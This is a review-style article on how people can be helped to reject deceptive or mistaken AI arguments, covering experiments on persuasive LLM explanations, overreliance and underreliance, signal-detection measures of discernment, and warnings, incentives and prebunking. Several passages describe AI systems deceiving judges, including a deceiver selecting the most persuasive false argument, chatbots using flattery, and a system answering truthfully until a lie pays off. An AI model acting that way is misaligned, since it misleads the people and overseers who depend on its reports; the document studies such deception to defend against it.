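# Helping people reject deceptive AI arguments: reflection prompts, questions, flags and inoculation

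## Why false AI arguments are hard to reject, and the defences people have tried

People now ask AI systems to check facts, explain test results, solve problems and review work that they cannot easily check themselves. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. They can argue for a false conclusion as fluently as for a true one. A deceptive argument is one that supports a false conclusion or discredits a true one, and the judge is the person who has to decide whether to accept it. Psychologists, interface designers and medical researchers have tried many ways to help judges reject such arguments, from a one-line instruction to think again to software that marks suspect passages. It is hard to do this without also making people reject good arguments.

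An AI system marks the false headline "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2" as TRUE. The system justifies this by saying that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, announced a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities including Raleigh. These details are specific and on the right subject, but they include neither "Abort-a-Palooza" nor April 2, so a judge could believe all of them and still have no reason to believe the headline. To notice this, the judge has to ask whether the headline follows from the explanation, but it is more natural to ask whether the explanation sounds right.

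Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested 589 Americans on items like this one. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for a set of headlines. They ranked the results by software, checked the facts and the logic by hand, and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, and the rest saw a verdict with an explanation. Roughly half of the feedback was wrong. The regression in the paper implies these average ratings:

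| What the AI showed | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The bare wrong verdict did most of the damage. The explanation then pushed ratings about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction, enough that people ended up believing the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. (The paper gives the added effect of explanations as +0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. Both are interaction terms, and the second has to be added to the first, which leaves −0.40.)

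How much explanations add to an AI's persuasiveness may depend on the subject. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also gave results for 610 people who rated trivia. The AI's wrong verdicts swayed them strongly, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. The claim in both titles, that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones, also has weaker support than the main result. The comparison was not in the preregistered plan, and people who already lean the right way have less room to move when an honest AI agrees with them.

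The participants answered three questions from the cognitive reflection test, each with a tempting wrong answer that people avoid only by stopping to check. Higher scores made no detectable difference to how far wrong verdicts moved people, with or without explanations. Danry and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and three questions measure reflectiveness crudely, so a modest protective effect could still exist. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines somewhat more when a deceptive explanation was attached.

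A thoughtful temperament may still help in some settings, though nobody should count on it as the safeguard. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic puzzles with a chatbot. Those who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought, resisted persuasion best.

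### False premises and invalid inferences

In the headline experiment, people rated false headlines about a third of a point lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Validity made no detectable difference for true headlines.

An argument can fail because one of its premises, the claims it starts from, is false, or because its inference is invalid, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true. The bus-tour explanation has an invalid inference. Another deceptive explanation, about the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", has a false premise. It said the headline was false because Biden had never visited troops in Poland. That conclusion follows from the premise, so the judge can't find the error by studying the wording and has to know, or look up, where Biden went.

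Some defences address only the inference. A lesson on fallacies, or a program that looks for gaps in reasoning, could help with the bus tour example but not with the Poland one. It would also miss an explanation that only repeats the claim. For example, the explanation for a false headline about Elon Musk offering to buy and delete Facebook largely repeats that he had offered to buy it, and Danry and colleagues class it as valid.

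A true conclusion can also have an invalid argument behind it. Another true headline was that Newsmax, a conservative news network, planned to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump. The only evidence in the honest explanation was that the network had backed Trump and hired a former campaign manager of his. Danry and colleagues rightly label this argument invalid. A reader who rejected every poorly argued conclusion would wrongly reject this one.

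The finding about validity is also weak evidence for a training programme. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false. Four of those came with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one, so the comparison is partly between different headlines. One of the seven reported that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which few people would believe whatever explanation came with it.

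### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who always follows an accurate system may score well, but is only complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the vocabulary to older research on human advice, specifically the judge-advisor framework, in which one person receives advice from another and decides what to do with it.

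Clinical researchers usually speak of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, finds evidence of it in medical diagnosis and everyday chatbot use. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. People may therefore fail to reject an error either because they don't see it or because they don't think looking for it is worth the effort.

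Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies. Making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. But they find limited evidence that education about AI protects people from manipulation, and users who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. Labelling text as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

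Underreliance, or failing to use correct AI help, gets less attention than overreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. It can also be more common. In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use correct AI help, while they gave up a correct answer because of wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time. When two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, people gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

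Explanations seem to help or hurt depending on the task. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations raised reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and did not improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They raised agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 27.5% to 47.5%, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Explanations may have helped here because LSAT questions tend to contain everything a reader needs to check the reasoning.

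Judging answers to problems you couldn't solve yourself is closer to checking an expert's work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Shown the answer alone, they accepted about 61% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones, not far from guessing. An explanation arguing for the answer raised those figures to 75% and 58%. An explanation with arguments both for and against gave 68% and 47%, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers among the five versions tested. Each group had just 25 people, so the differences on wrong answers are suggestive at best.

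### When the defences act

*Show me the evidence* (2026) separates defences that push people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them gauge how reliable the AI is. Sorting defences by when they are used is more useful for comparing them, because timing determines what information about the argument a defence can use and what the judge has already decided.

Some defences are given before people see a deceptive argument. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument or technique together with its refutation, in the hope that they will recognise the real thing later. Training courses, such as those for physicians who use diagnostic AI, are another example. Both can reach many people cheaply, but they rely on someone correctly predicting which tricks or errors will turn up, and on people remembering the lesson when they need it.

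Other defences act after the judge sees the problem but before they commit to an answer. The least demanding are instructions to reflect, general warnings and incentives for accuracy, which the researchers Shaw and Nave included in their experiments. Cognitive forcing requires the judge to do some reasoning first, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the judge has written one down. In AI-framed questioning, the AI presents the relevant consideration as a question and doesn't give a verdict. In the bus tour example, it might ask whether a tour for one campaign is evidence of a different event on April 2. All of these defences can in principle work on errors that nobody foresaw, provided the judge can make progress on the problem alone. For example, making someone attempt an entrance-exam physics problem helps little if they have no idea how to solve it.

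While someone is reading, software can check the text itself. A flag is an automatic mark on a passage that a checking system classifies as fallacious, false or manipulative. Flags save the judge from searching for errors, but they make the judgement depend on the checker, since a judge who trusts the flags will tend to accept whatever they miss. The arguments for and against in the study by Palod and colleagues are also shown during reading, but the reader still has to weigh them.

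Conversation needs its own defences because a chatbot can answer objections, change its argument and flatter the user. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot persuaded people substantially more than simply stating the answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with success. A just-in-time warning, which appears when a suspect message arrives, is meant to interrupt this persuasion. Experience alone does not seem to protect people. When participants never learned the right answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for one that was always right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21%. This feedback helped a lot, but people checking long expert reasoning seldom have the correct answer to compare it with.

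### Honest mistakes and planted errors

A misleading AI argument may be an honest mistake or a deliberate deception. The deceiver may be a person who instructs a system to argue for a falsehood or, in the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers, the system itself. Mistaken and deceptive arguments can look identical, but a deceiver can draft several arguments and use the one most likely to persuade the judge, whereas a mistaken model does not choose its errors for their persuasive power. A defence that works well against mistakes may therefore do worse against a deceiver who knows about it.

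Most studies introduce their errors deliberately. Danry and colleagues generated five deceptive explanations per headline and selected among them, roughly as a deceiver would, although each explanation was only one or two sentences of GPT-3 text. Jones and colleagues told their chatbot which answer to argue for. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, used wrong answers that the model DeepSeek R1 had given by mistake.

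Researchers who plant or select the AI's errors know the truth and can control how often the AI is wrong. They often set the error rate far higher than a usable product's. In the headline and entrance-exam experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Palod and colleagues give a good reason for a high error rate, which is that people who trusted everything would look like excellent judges if the AI were nearly always right. But when half the items are wrong, people who distrust everything reject every falsehood and still get half the items right.

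## Measuring whether a defence improves judgment or only adds distrust

People who reject more false arguments after a warning may have become better at recognising them, or they may be rejecting more of everything. Researchers can't tell which from a trial that shows people only false arguments. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) criticise research on false news for this reason in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. When a study contains only false headlines, someone who disbelieves all news looks like an excellent judge. Rejecting a truth can also mean believing a falsehood, since a person who dismisses true reports that a vaccine works may conclude that it doesn't.

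A trial that counts only the errors caught can miss a rise in wrongly rejected correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each recommendation either met all of the customer's requirements or broke one of them, and some came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. People may not react to detail in this way, but if they did, a count of the errors they caught would not show it.

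### Discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from a general readiness to say yes. For judges of arguments it starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of sound arguments that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false arguments that the judge accepts. (Here a sound argument is a good argument for a true conclusion, and a false argument is one for a false conclusion.)

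The theory assumes that a judge finds each argument more or less convincing and accepts those above some threshold. It also assumes that how convincing sound arguments seem follows a bell curve, and that false arguments follow another of the same width, usually with a lower average. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25.

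If a judge accepts 90% of sound arguments, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations below the average sound argument. If the same judge accepts 60% of false arguments, it lies 0.25 below the average false one. The average sound argument is therefore 1.03 standard deviations more convincing to this judge than the average false argument. This distance measures discernment:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

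A judge who can't tell the two apart at all has a d' of 0. Response bias is the distance between the threshold and the point halfway between the two averages:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that the judge leans towards rejecting. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so their signs for c are the other way round.)

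Imagine that this judge now reads a warning that AI arguments can mislead, and then accepts 75% of sound arguments and 40% of false ones:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted (H) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False arguments accepted (F) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Discernment (d') | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | −0.21 |
| Correct judgments per 100, if 80 arguments are sound | 80 | 72 |
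| Correct judgments per 100, if 50 arguments are sound | 65 | 67.5 |

Acceptance of false arguments has fallen by a third because response bias has moved towards rejection. Discernment is slightly lower.

The same calculation changes how to interpret the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against an answer lowered acceptance of correct answers as well as wrong ones, compared with one-sided explanations. The acceptance rates imply a d' of about 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.47 for one-sided ones, a small difference given how small the groups were. Most of the apparent protection came from participants being less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Participants distinguished correct from wrong answers better with either kind of explanation than with the answer alone, which gives a d' of 0.20.

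Guay and colleagues recommend a simpler measure of discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. It works with rating scales and does not assume bell curves, but a change in response bias can move it. In the hypothetical example, H − F rises from 0.30 to 0.35 even though d' falls, because the judge was so lenient at first that a stricter threshold reduces acceptance of false arguments more than acceptance of sound ones. Guay and colleagues also ask researchers to report the effects on true and false items separately, which would reveal what happened here.

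The d' measure assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true. It also can't be calculated when a judge accepts every sound argument or no false ones, because z is then infinite. This happens easily in short experiments, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the numbers of acceptances and rejections for both sound and false arguments.

An average threshold can also hide different thresholds for different topics. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng note in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people accept claims that suit their beliefs more readily than claims that don't. They recommend calculating c separately for the two kinds of claim, since a defence could make people stricter only towards conclusions they already disliked. Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation games improve discernment. A reanalysis cited by Gawronski and colleagues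 found only a stricter threshold, but a later reanalysis of 33 inoculation studies, described in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, found better discernment and no added bias.

### How often the AI is wrong

The warning in the example reduces the number of correct judgments when more than about 57 of every 100 arguments are sound. If 80 are sound, the judge wrongly rejects twelve more sound arguments and catches four more false ones, so correct judgments fall from 80 to 72. If 95 are sound, the judge wrongly rejects about fourteen more sound arguments and catches one more false one. If 50 are sound, the judge wrongly rejects 7.5 more sound arguments and catches ten more false ones, so correct judgments rise from 65 to 67.5.

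These totals treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. When 80 arguments in 100 are sound, the warning is still worthwhile if accepting a false argument does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A pharmacist checking AI advice on drug interactions might accept rejecting more sound arguments, because a false one could injure a patient, while rejecting a sound one only means a second look. Guay and colleagues say that researchers who weight the two mistakes differently should declare the weights before the experiment. Otherwise, researchers can too easily choose weights that make the defence look good.

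In many tasks, people already reject AI advice too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d' of about 0.43, which is poor discernment, and a c of about 0.63, which is a strong lean towards rejection.

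The AI disagreed with people in about 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in 13. At the rates above, people ended up with the correct answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been correct in 21. More distrust would have reduced their overreliance but made them less accurate.

Berger and colleagues also worked out which bias is best in theory. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person should not lean towards accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. The person should accept advice more readily the more accurate the AI is by comparison, and less readily if the person is the more accurate one. In one dataset, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people with 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice.

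These results don't show that people are too sceptical of AI arguments in general, because most of the systems in the ten datasets labelled images or short texts and didn't argue for their labels at length. A fluent explanation can make people too trusting, as it did in the entrance-exam experiment. Anyone who introduces a defence therefore needs to know whether its users already trust AI too much or too little.

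### Measures used in studies of people and AI

Most of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked participants for an answer, showed them the AI's advice, and let them revise. Researchers can then look only at disagreements, where following the AI means changing one's mind. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, calculate two rates from these disagreements.

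Relative AI reliance (also called relative LLM reliance) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when switching would improve theirs. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when the AI's would be no better. Among disagreements, the first equals H and the second equals 1 − F. The 34% and 80% in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues are these two measures. A defence has clearly improved discernment if it raises one without lowering the other.

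Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and call the result the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. Like simple subtraction, the ratio can rise when people only become more distrustful. In the hypothetical example, it would rise from 1.50 to 1.88 although the judge's discernment did not improve. Looking at the two rates separately is safer, and Bo and colleagues report both. In their experiment with 400 people, three ways of presenting a chatbot's advice more cautiously reduced overreliance but generally reduced useful reliance as well.

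Not all researchers define the two rates the same way. Bo and colleagues count it as correct self-reliance when a person and the AI give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and the person refuses to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a definition that counts only people who started with the right answer. Percentages from different studies may therefore measure slightly different things.

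Other common measures are less informative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer, and the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. Neither depends on whether the AI was right. Overall accuracy does, but it mixes discernment with response bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased adherence to both correct and wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the two increases, so the gain isn't evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

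Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measured overreliance directly and only 8 measured underreliance. Twenty of them used novices.

Measures based on disagreement suit problems that people can attempt themselves. Someone checking a long expert argument may have no first answer, so there is no disagreement to analyse. These measures also ignore people who agreed with a false answer from the start, though a good defence might have made them reconsider. In both cases, it is better to calculate H and F over all the arguments people see.

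### Misinformation campaigns that lowered belief in true claims

In autumn 2022, researchers tested whether common measures against misinformation also make people doubt true information. They recruited 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong, and randomly assigned each person to one of six kinds of material or a control group. The material consisted of two posts on a mock Facebook page. Afterwards, everyone rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

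Half of the material imitated existing practice: fact-checks that name whoever made the false claim, tips on spotting misinformation, and news stories about misinformation. The other half consisted of versions meant to cause less distrust. Those fact-checks concentrated on the claim itself, the tips covered biased reporting, and the news stories explained that misinformation is not widespread. The American results, compared with the control group, were:

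| Material | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the source | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check concentrating on the claim | −0.37 | no detectable change |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no detectable change |
| Tips on spotting bias | no detectable change | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 |

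If the researchers had asked only about false claims, five of the six defences would have looked effective. But only the two kinds of fact-check widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Ordinary news about misinformation lowered belief in both by almost the same amount.

In Poland, both kinds of fact-check reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six materials reduced belief in true ones, by 0.13 to 0.16 points. Ordinary news about misinformation made Polish participants worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, the researchers detected no effects. The redesigned versions had much the same effects as the originals in all three places, perhaps because the changes were subtle. More than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had noticed the changes.

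Belief in true claims fell only slightly, by 0.11, or about a sixth of the standard deviation among Americans. Belief in false claims fell by 0.35, or about two fifths of the standard deviation. Five claims per person are too few to estimate anyone's d' and c well, and rating a one-line political claim is a very different task from checking an expert argument. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

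*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) found hints of the same trade-off with an AI tool that judges whether news items are true. People who saw explanations with a cautionary cue agreed less often with the tool's wrong verdicts, but possibly also less often with its correct ones. The experiment had too few wrong verdicts in each group to be conclusive.

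### Recognising a trick, reporting distrust and acting differently

A person can recognise a manipulative technique and still misjudge the claim it supports, because a true claim, like the Newsmax headline, can come with a bad argument. Yao cites an experiment in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at detecting it. The inoculation improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy.

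People's stated trust in a system is also a weak predictor of whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on an AI more did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Warnings can even make people trust a system more. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took a disclaimer on AI-generated information as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

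Decisions can also differ from beliefs. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which Americans distinguished true political information from false quite well when asked whether it was true, but said they were about as willing to share false information as true. Although they were more reluctant to share information than to believe it, this caution did not make them more selective. Similarly, someone might flag a chatbot's message as manipulative and still follow its recommendation.

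A trial should therefore measure whatever the defence is supposed to change. If the judge's job is to approve or reject an AI's answer, the main outcome has to be that decision. Trust ratings and tests of whether judges can spot tricks can help explain the result, but can't replace it.

### What a sound trial must contain

A trial needs both correct and incorrect items, and they should otherwise be as alike as possible. For each task, Chen and colleagues built a correct and an incorrect recommendation with the same evidence. Without this matching, a defence can seem to improve discernment because the incorrect items happened to be on easier subjects.

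A realistic error rate is harder to arrange than the even split between correct and wrong advice that Bo and colleagues also used. If only 5% of the items are wrong, a judge who sees twenty will meet one error on average, which is far too few to estimate that judge's F. One solution is to measure H and F on a balanced set and calculate the results for other error rates, as in the example with 80 and 50 sound arguments. This works only if the judge's threshold stays the same when the error rate changes.

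Thresholds appear to move with experience. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone, though neither accuracy nor d' differed detectably. In two of the three groups with recommendations, the threshold also dropped between the practice round, which included feedback, and the test. People who knew more about the task had better discernment, but their thresholds were no different. Researchers should therefore follow a balanced trial with one that has a realistic error rate and enough judges or long enough sessions to include a useful number of errors.

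The no-AI baseline shows whether a defence preserves any of the AI's benefit. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. A defence that made everyone ignore the AI would remove both the benefit and the harm. The baseline also shows how many mistakes the AI caused. In Yao's experiment, people who saw only the tool's verdict ended up agreeing with about 61% of its wrong verdicts, but some of them would have given the same answer unaided. Comparing people who work alone, with the AI, and with both the AI and the defence would separate these effects.

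Finally, some of the judges should take another test after a delay, with both correct and incorrect items. The American follow-up found that both gains and losses had disappeared within a week, but a different defence could leave people distrustful after they have forgotten how to recognise a bad argument.

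## Instructions to reflect, general warnings and incentives

The simplest defences change only what judges are told or paid, not the interface. Instructions to think carefully should help judges notice errors they would otherwise miss. Rewards for correct answers should give them a reason to look for errors. Disclaimers that AI may be wrong and labels on AI-written text should lower judges' trust, so that they check the AI's answer more carefully or give it less weight.

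Instructions to reflect, general warnings and incentives don't show people which answers are wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and an AI answers that the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone who adds up the prices gets $1.20 and can reject the answer. But if the AI gives the wrong colour for the team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*, a judge who doesn't remember the uniform won't find the error by thinking harder. A reward or a warning might make this judge more distrustful without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

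### How often people follow an AI on simple puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, from the same cognitive reflection test that Danry and colleagues used. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, counting a small online replication. Most participants could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, randomly assigned hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way.

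In Study 1, with 359 people, those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right, which is 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 14 points lower (15 in the paper's abstract). They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. They were also more confident (77%) than people working alone (65%).

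Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. However, they count every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender, even if the person checked it and missed the mistake. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability followed wrong advice less often, so ability may matter as well as effort.

### Time to think and reminders about accuracy

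Shaw and Nave's Study 2 gives indirect evidence about an instruction to think carefully, which they did not test. Some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. On one puzzle without the AI, people with unlimited time were right 46.9% of the time, compared with 32.6% for those with 30 seconds. With the AI available, the figures were 51.9% and 38.9%.

More time therefore helped people solve puzzles, but it did not stop them from following bad advice. Those with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong answers, and those in a hurry followed 72.3%. Unlimited time may have made people somewhat more willing to follow correct advice, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference in how selective the two groups were. An instruction to reflect might work better than unlimited time, since people don't necessarily use the extra time.

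An accuracy prompt is a narrower instruction that makes people consider whether something is true, for example by having them rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they start. Such prompts suit social media, where someone may share a false story without thinking about whether it is true.

A judge who must approve or reject an AI's answer is already thinking about accuracy. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, participants rated the truth of every item, and wrong verdicts still swayed them. Accuracy prompts are therefore more likely to help people who casually pass on AI output than people who review it. They may also help people apply something they have just learned, as in the inoculation experiment that Yao cites.

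### Rewards for correct answers

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
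| Solved the puzzle when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the AI.)

Participants rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed correct advice slightly more often. These rates imply that they became much better at telling good advice from bad (d' rose from 0.31 to 1.22) and only a little more reluctant to accept advice in general (c moved from −1.00 to −0.81).

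The last row of the table weakens the evidence that rewards and feedback protect people from AI errors. They improved accuracy by about 22 points on the puzzle without the AI, so people had become better at solving puzzles in general. Wrong AI answers still left that group about 19 points below its unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for the other group. These gaps are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the AI, but they don't show that wrong answers had become less harmful.

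The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback alone can be powerful, as Jones and colleagues found with their accurate and inaccurate chatbots. In Study 3, the feedback would have shown participants that the chatbot was often wrong. But giving feedback or paying people for being right requires someone to know the correct answers, and in expert work nobody may know them until much later.

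*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI model almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything if they declined.

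With the AI available, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the last. People without the AI got roughly 30% right. When the AI was optional, people with money at stake consulted it less often. The advice was nearly always wrong, so any extra distrust would have improved their results. These experiments therefore can't show whether the stakes helped people tell good advice from bad.

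People who can't find an error can still admit they don't know the answer, but access to the AI made participants much less likely to do so. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer 41% of the time without the AI and 8% with it. Based on the reported rates, they lost about six cents per question with the AI and about half a cent without it.

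People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, people under time pressure rejected about 20% of the wrong answers they received, but in roughly two thirds of those cases their own answer was wrong too. With rewards and feedback, their own answer was wrong in only about one in eight rejections.

### When it is rational to accept the AI's answer

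Accepting an answer from a source that is usually right can be sensible. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that deferring to AI may be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

Study 1 supports this objection. Although the AI was wrong half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, access would improve their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. For the participants with rewards and feedback in Study 3, who were better at the puzzles, the break-even point is about 53%. Participants in Study 1 had no feedback to help them learn how often the AI was wrong, and no obvious reason to suspect that it was unreliable.

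Whether to check an answer also depends on the judge's chance of finding an error. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, f the probability that a check would reveal an error if there were one, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × f × L > k

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the judge would spot half its errors, checking is worthwhile only when avoiding an error is worth more than 40 times the effort of the check. If the judge would spot only one error in twenty, it has to be worth more than 400 times the effort. Both figures would be higher if the judge sometimes rejected correct answers after checking them. An instruction to think carefully may just waste time for a judge who has almost no chance of finding the error. But in the bat-and-ball puzzle, a check takes a few seconds and almost always works.

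The argument for deferring to an AI is weaker when the AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to the answer in question. A system that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong far more often on the hardest problems. A deceptive AI could also answer accurately until a lie becomes valuable, so a good record would be little protection against that lie. And if the judge's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, a judge who always defers will catch none of them.

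Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that the AI got wrong so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to get good answers. But participants didn't know how bad the advice was, so following it may have been reasonable given what they knew, even though it made them less accurate. Some newer models the researchers checked often answered the same questions correctly, except the hardest one, about a character's vehicle.

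### Disclaimers that AI may be wrong

Lowering trust hurts accuracy when the AI is right. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect. A disclaimer that reduces trust equally in both cases would only change response bias.

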